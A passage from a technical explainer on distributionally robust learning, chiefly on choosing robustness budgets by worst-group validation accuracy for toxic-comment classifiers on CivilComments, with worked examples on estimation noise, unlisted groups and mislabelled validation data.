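3. On the other half, consider every slice across that direction that contains at least a chosen share of the cases, say 10%. Find the narrowest intervals that still cover 90% of the outcomes in the worst slice.
4. Find the radius at which DRO gives intervals of that width.

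Suppose covering the worst slice requires a threshold at the 97th percentile of all the scores. A ball must then allow coverage to fall from 97% to 90%. If distance is half the χ² divergence, the radius is

(0.97 − 0.90)² / (2 · 0.97 · 0.03) = 0.084.

A radius of 0.084 is much too small for the ball to contain the slices, because a slice with a tenth of the cases is at a distance of (1 − 0.1)/(2 · 0.1) = 4.5 from the full data. The radius only makes the intervals wide enough to cover these slices. The intervals also keep their coverage, apart from a small sampling correction, under any other shift within that radius.

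Cauchois and colleagues call their way of estimating plausible shifts well motivated but still heuristic. They argue that the variation in current data suggests how much future data may vary, and they see no reason to expect future data to shift less than the subsets already observed. They prove that the method approaches the right coverage for all slices of the chosen size under strong assumptions, including that the same direction is worst for every interval width.

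The user still has to choose the smallest share of the data a slice may contain, and a smaller share generally leads to a larger radius. The slices change only the mix of features, while the relationship between features and outcomes stays the same as in the current data. If similar houses cost more near the ocean for reasons the features do not capture, no slice of the eastern districts will show it.

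## Classifying toxic comments with the budget set by the worst group

A toxic-comment classifier can be accurate on average and still fail on comments about particular groups of people. In their experiment on this task, Chen and colleagues therefore chose the budget that gave each method the highest accuracy on its worst group of validation comments, a rule they call minimax validation selection. The rule requires a list of groups and an accuracy estimate for each, and these estimates are least reliable for the smallest groups.

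### Sixteen overlapping groups

The comments come from CivilComments, a public data set that records whether each comment is toxic and which identities it mentions. The version in this experiment uses eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, black and white. Pairing each identity with each label, toxic or non-toxic, gives 16 groups, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims. The groups overlap, because one comment can mention both women and Christians. A comment that mentions none of the eight identities belongs to no group and counts only towards the average.

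Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the 16 groups. It can be far below average accuracy because most comments are non-toxic. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) lists 244,436 comments in the data set, with about 18% in the smaller, toxic class. A classifier that called every comment non-toxic would be right about 82% of the time, but its accuracy would be zero in the eight groups of toxic comments.

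### GroupDRO and the contamination layer

GroupDRO, a method that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020, trains for the worst group directly:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ, zᵢ),

where the sum covers the n_g training cases in group g. Its ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups. If three groups have average losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, no mixture of them can average more than 0.9, so the opponent puts all the weight on the third group. GroupDRO has no robustness budget, since the list of groups fixes the ambiguity set.

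In practice, the method keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses after every training step. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Just Train Twice* that it is not designed for overlapping groups. For CivilComments, they trained it on four non-overlapping groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any listed identity. Chen and colleagues also train with non-overlapping groups and use the 16 overlapping ones to measure accuracy.

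Their own method, LV-Group, adds a contamination layer to GroupDRO. It minimises

(1 − ε) · (average loss of the worst group) + ε · (highest loss),

which is the mean-plus-supremum loss from the stock-ordering problem with the worst group in place of the mean. Suppose the worst group has an average loss of 0.9 and the costliest comment has a loss of 4. At ε = 0.45 the total is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 4 = 2.3, and nearly four fifths of it comes from a single comment.

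In theory the highest loss covers every possible comment in a bounded region. The software instead uses the comments in the current batch, the small random sample that the classifier sees in one training step. It also replaces the maximum by a smooth approximation,

m + T · ln[ (1/n) Σ exp((ℓᵢ − m)/T) ],

where m is the highest loss among the n comments and T = 0.1. For losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 3, this gives 2.89. The opponent can therefore only repeat comments that are already in the data, which is the limitation that CVaR has.

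### Selecting the budget

The selection procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier for each of 21 budgets, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.
2. For each budget, keep the version from the training epoch (one pass through the training data) with the lowest mean loss on the validation comments.
3. Calculate that version's accuracy in each of the 16 validation groups and note the lowest.
4. Choose the budget for which this lowest accuracy is highest.

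Steps 2 and 4 use different criteria. The mean loss mostly reflects common kinds of comments, so the epoch with the lowest mean loss may not have the best worst-group accuracy.

All the methods use the same simple classifier. It assigns the words of a comment to 4,096 slots and applies a linear formula to the result. Chen and colleagues also removed comments with unusual words from LV-Group's training data, as their method requires a bounded region. They averaged the test results over 20 repetitions:

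| Method | Chosen budget | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LV-Group | 0.45 | 0.828 | 0.516 |
| GroupDRO | none | 0.770 | 0.456 |
| GroupDRO without unusual comments | none | 0.768 | 0.453 |
| χ² DRO | 0.5 | 0.798 | 0.247 |
| CVaR | 0.05 | 0.835 | 0.230 |
| Contamination layer without groups | 0.6 | 0.899 | 0.185 |
| ERM | none | 0.891 | 0.022 |

LV-Group did better than GroupDRO on both measures. Removing unusual comments does not explain the improvement, since it made almost no difference to GroupDRO. The contamination layer alone does not explain it either, since it reached only 0.185 without the groups. At a budget of zero, LV-Group is the same as GroupDRO with unusual comments removed, so the layer could have been left out if validation results had been better without it.

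The gain of six percentage points is large compared with the standard deviation across repetitions, which was one point for LV-Group and half a point for GroupDRO. But every repetition used the same test comments, so these standard deviations don't measure how much the result would change with new comments. When Chen and colleagues replaced the linear formula with a small neural network, LV-Group again did six points better on the worst group, with an accuracy of 0.485 compared with 0.425 for GroupDRO. This time LV-Group had the lower mean accuracy, 0.829 compared with 0.856.

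Tossing a coin for each comment would give an accuracy of about 0.5 in every group. That is a higher worst-group accuracy than any method in the table achieves except LV-Group, which is only slightly better. Chen and colleagues chose the simple classifier to compare training methods, not to reach the highest accuracy. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses pretrained language models for text, and in its benchmark even ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 0.63 on CivilComments. Still, anyone who selects by the worst group should also set a minimum for average performance, because otherwise they may choose a useless classifier.

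The rule also doesn't account for how many harmless comments a classifier flags for each toxic one it finds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are toxic. One classifier correctly classifies 80% of each kind, so it flags 80 toxic comments and 180 harmless ones. Another flags only 50 toxic comments but just 18 harmless ones. The first has better worst-group accuracy, but its precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, is only 31%, compared with 74% for the second. Yang and colleagues found a similar conflict on real data, where models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision.

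### Why 0.45 is not a contamination rate

The chosen budget does not mean that 45% of comments are contaminated. Nobody added contamination to the test data, and the procedure used only training and validation comments, whose distribution does not depend on the contamination rate at deployment. The same comments also led to budgets of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.6 for other methods, which should roughly agree if they were estimates of one rate.

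The budgets differ partly because they measure different things. In CVaR, 0.05 means that the method averages the largest 5% of losses, so a smaller number gives more protection. For χ² DRO, Chen and colleagues scaled the radius so that a budget of 1 lets the opponent put all the weight on one comment in the batch. At 0.5, the opponent can split all the weight equally between about two comments, whatever the batch size.

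LV-Group's budget depends on the scale of the highest-loss term. At a budget of 0.45, this term has 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 times the weight of the worst-group term. If a different approximation halved the highest loss for every classifier, this ratio would have to double to 1.64 to keep the same balance. The budget would then be 0.62, and the trained classifier would be the same.

A budget of 0.45 is therefore a setting that worked well for one classifier, loss function and set of validation groups. Good results on all 16 groups protect against a change in how often people mention each identity, as long as the comments within each group stay the same.

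### Average accuracy as the criterion

Researchers knew before this experiment that the selection criterion can matter as much as the training method. In 2021, Liu and colleagues compared two ways of tuning three methods that do not use group labels in training. One was CVaR. Another was their own method, Just Train Twice, which trains a model, gives extra weight to the cases it got wrong and trains again. The third, Learning from Failure, trains two models together and uses the first to find difficult cases for the second. They tuned each method once for average validation accuracy and once for worst-group validation accuracy, with these worst-group results on test data:

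| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Waterbirds contains pictures of land birds and waterbirds, usually in front of a matching background. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair, which is much rarer among the men in the pictures. A model can do well on average by relying on the background in Waterbirds or on gender in CelebA. Tuning for the worst group added 14 to 53 percentage points. Tuning for the average typically led to longer training and weaker regularisation, the penalties that keep a model simple.

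Yang and colleagues studied when to stop training, which corresponds to step 2 of the procedure above. For many methods on six data sets, they compared stopping rules that use no group labels with an oracle that picks the stopping point with the best worst-group test accuracy. On CivilComments, stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group test accuracy that averaged 13.7 percentage points below the oracle's. The average gap was 3.2 points when stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, which here is the lower of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments. Across the six data sets, the average gaps for the two rules were 15.0 and 1.8 points, respectively.

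That comparison does not include Chen and colleagues' rule of stopping at the lowest mean loss. But mean loss, like overall accuracy, depends mostly on common cases, so the rule may have lowered worst-group accuracy by several points for some of their methods. The drop may differ between methods. Repeating the experiment with worst-class accuracy in step 2 would show whether LV-Group's lead depends on the stopping rule.

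Worst-class accuracy may work particularly well on CivilComments because much of the difficulty comes from the shortage of toxic comments. Liu and colleagues found that balancing the two labels in training gave about the same worst-group accuracy as GroupDRO on this data set.

### Noise in the lowest accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is hard to estimate because the worst group is often small. In the version of CivilComments that Yang and colleagues used, the smallest group makes up 0.7% of the training set. If it makes up the same share of the validation set, which has 24,278 comments, it has about 160 comments there.

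Suppose there are 16 independent groups of 200 comments each, and the classifier's true accuracy is 0.5 in every group. The measured accuracy in one group then has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5/200) = 0.035.

The lowest of 16 independent normal values is on average 1.77 standard deviations below their mean, so the expected minimum is 0.5 − 1.77 × 0.035 = 0.44. The classifier appears six points worse than it is in any group. With 64 such groups, the expected minimum would be 0.42. Mussard and colleagues give a simpler formula for G groups with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

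μ − σ√(2 ln G).

They present it as the exact expected minimum, but for normal values it is only a lower bound. For the 16 groups it also gives 0.42.

Choosing among 21 budgets adds an error in the other direction. Suppose all 21 classifiers have a true accuracy of 0.5 in every group and their measurement errors are independent. Each classifier's lowest measured group accuracy then averages 0.44, but the highest of these 21 values averages 0.47. The selected classifier's validation score is therefore about three points higher than it would be on a new sample of the same size, though still three points below the true accuracy. This error is smaller in the real procedure because all the classifiers are scored on the same validation comments and neighbouring budgets tend to produce similar classifiers.

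If all the budgets were equally good, picking the wrong one would do no harm. The noise matters more when it favours one kind of classifier over another. Compare these two, again with 200 comments per group:

| | True accuracies | True minimum | Expected measured minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven classifier | 0.50 in one group, 0.80 in fifteen | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Even classifier | 0.52 in all sixteen | 0.52 | 0.46 |

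The even classifier has higher true accuracy in its worst group, but the uneven one will usually have the higher minimum on the validation data. An unlucky sample in any of the 16 groups can set the even classifier's minimum, while only the weak group can realistically set the uneven one's. Selecting by the lowest measured accuracy therefore works against the classifiers the rule is meant to find, those that treat all groups alike.

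Liu and colleagues also tested smaller validation sets. With a tenth of the usual Waterbirds validation set, or 119 pictures, Just Train Twice still had a worst-group test accuracy of 86.9%. With a twentieth, or about 60 pictures, it fell to 76.0%. There are four groups, so the smallest had at most 15 pictures. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set was still 993 pictures, and accuracy did not fall.

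Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Shaky Prepend*, found the same pattern in simulations where the setting with the lowest total loss was not the best for the worst group. With 26,000 training points, tuning for the worst group improved its results. With 260, it was unreliable, and for one randomized method it led to a higher worst-group loss than tuning for total loss. They advise tuning for the measure that matters in the application if there is enough validation data, and say that total loss is often more reliable if there isn't.

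### Averaging several poor groups

Another way to reduce the noise is to average accuracy over the worst few groups. Mussard and colleagues tested this with pictures of birds, dogs, plants and other subjects, which they redrew in different visual styles. Each combination of subject and style is a group, so eight subjects in eight styles give 64 groups. They took a method that trains on equal numbers of pictures from every group and tuned it by either the lowest group accuracy on validation data or the average of the three lowest. In both cases they judged the final model by its single worst test group.

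With 64 groups, averaging the lowest three gave better results than tuning for the worst group alone on five of the six data sets. The improvement was clearest for birds, where worst-group accuracy rose from 84.2% to 94.2%, and for one set of plants, where it rose from 59.5% to 66.9%. Even tuning for plain average accuracy did better than tuning for the worst group on four of the six. With 16 groups, the number in the toxic-comment experiment, averaging the lowest three did better on only three of six data sets. These results support averaging when there are many groups, but do not show that it would have improved the choice of 0.45.

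An average can also hide one very bad group. Accuracies of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.80 average 0.63, which is higher than three accuracies of 0.60. In *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) propose a compromise that gives less weight to groups with lower losses. They rank the groups from highest loss to lowest and divide the i-th group's loss by log₂(i + 1), so the first three weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.5. With error rates as the losses, the total weighted loss is 0.93 for the uneven accuracies and 0.85 for the even ones, so the even ones are preferred. The user still has to choose how many groups to include.

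Their second reason for looking beyond the single worst group was that the groups in deployment may be new. In their Amazon data, each group is one customer's reviews. ERM's lowest accuracy for any customer was 24% in the training data, 6% among the new customers in the validation set and 12% among a different set of new customers in the test set. Knowing which validation customer has the lowest accuracy does little to predict which new customer will have the lowest accuracy in deployment.

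### Missing labels and missing groups

Minimax validation selection requires someone to record which identities each validation comment mentions. Labelling only the validation set takes less work than labelling the training set as well, since the validation sets that Liu and colleagues used are two to ten times smaller than the training sets. But GroupDRO and LV-Group also use group labels in training, so they need both sets labelled.

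Some methods estimate the groups instead. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) work with a model that was trained on many tables of data and can predict outcomes in a new table from labelled examples. They cluster the training cases for each outcome by how similarly the model represents them, then apply GroupDRO to the clusters. They use no true group labels for training or for choosing settings. Average worst-group accuracy on five data sets rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, but in predicting incomes within Massachusetts, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0% to 70.9%.

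Groups that nobody thought to list are a harder problem. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) notes that methods based on predefined groups give no guarantee for new ones. A group can be missing from the list even when all its members belong to listed groups. Suppose 200 validation comments mention women and 200 mention Muslims, with 40 comments in both groups. A classifier could be right about 70% of each group but only 20% of the 40 comments that mention Muslim women. The worst-group score over the two listed groups would still be 70%.

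Chen and colleagues intend the contamination layer to cover cases that the grouping doesn't capture, but the selection rule sets the layer's size by accuracy on the listed groups. A budget that greatly helped an unlisted group would be selected only if it also helped the worst listed one. An analyst could test how well the selected budget works for an unlisted group by leaving one identity out of both the training groups and the selection, then measuring accuracy on comments that mention it. This test is similar to holding out a block of the California map, and it also assumes that future groups will resemble known ones.

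### Errors in the validation labels

The validation set may itself be contaminated. In CivilComments the toxicity label is part of the definition of each group, so an error in the label puts a comment in the wrong group. Suppose a group has 200 comments labelled toxic, of which 40 are really harmless. Two budgets produce these classifiers:

| | Accuracy on truly toxic comments | Accuracy on truly harmless comments | Measured accuracy in the toxic group |
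|---|---|---|---|
| First budget | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Second budget | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The first classifier is better on both toxic and harmless comments. But in the group labelled toxic, almost every harmless comment it correctly recognises counts as an error. The second classifier mistakes more harmless comments for toxic ones, and in this group those mistakes count as correct because the comments are mislabelled. If the group labelled harmless has no labelling errors, the second classifier's lowest measured accuracy is 0.60, compared with 0.57 for the first, so minimax validation selection picks the second.

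Errors in the training labels can also do damage, because at a budget of 0.45 a large part of LV-Group's objective comes from the comment with the highest loss in each batch, which may be mislabelled. Removing unusual comments does not prevent this, since the filter uses only the words, and a mislabelled comment can consist of ordinary words. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* instead restricts the opponent to groups that simple features can describe, so that a random collection of mislabelled cases cannot form a group. The user has to decide how simple the features must be.

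DORO also addresses errors in the training data, by ignoring the examples with the highest loss. Choosing its outlier fraction and minimal group size by worst-group validation accuracy works only if the validation labels are reliable. Otherwise, a setting that rightly ignored mislabelled comments in training would score lower, because correct predictions on similarly mislabelled validation comments would count as errors.

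Applying DORO's idea to the validation set does not solve this. Suppose the analyst discards the 20% of comments with the highest loss in every group, matching the true share of label errors in the example. The first classifier disagreed with the labels on 86 of the 200 comments in the toxic group, and the second disagreed on 80. If the 40 discarded comments all come from these apparent mistakes, the accuracies rise to 114/160 = 0.71 and 120/160 = 0.75, and the second classifier still scores higher. As long as every group contains enough apparent mistakes, discarding a fixed share divides all the accuracies by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

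Having people recheck the labels in the smallest groups would be more useful, since these groups contain few comments but often determine the choice. In the example, moving the 40 harmless comments to the correct group would give the first classifier a minimum of 0.70 and the second 0.60, so the rule would pick the first.
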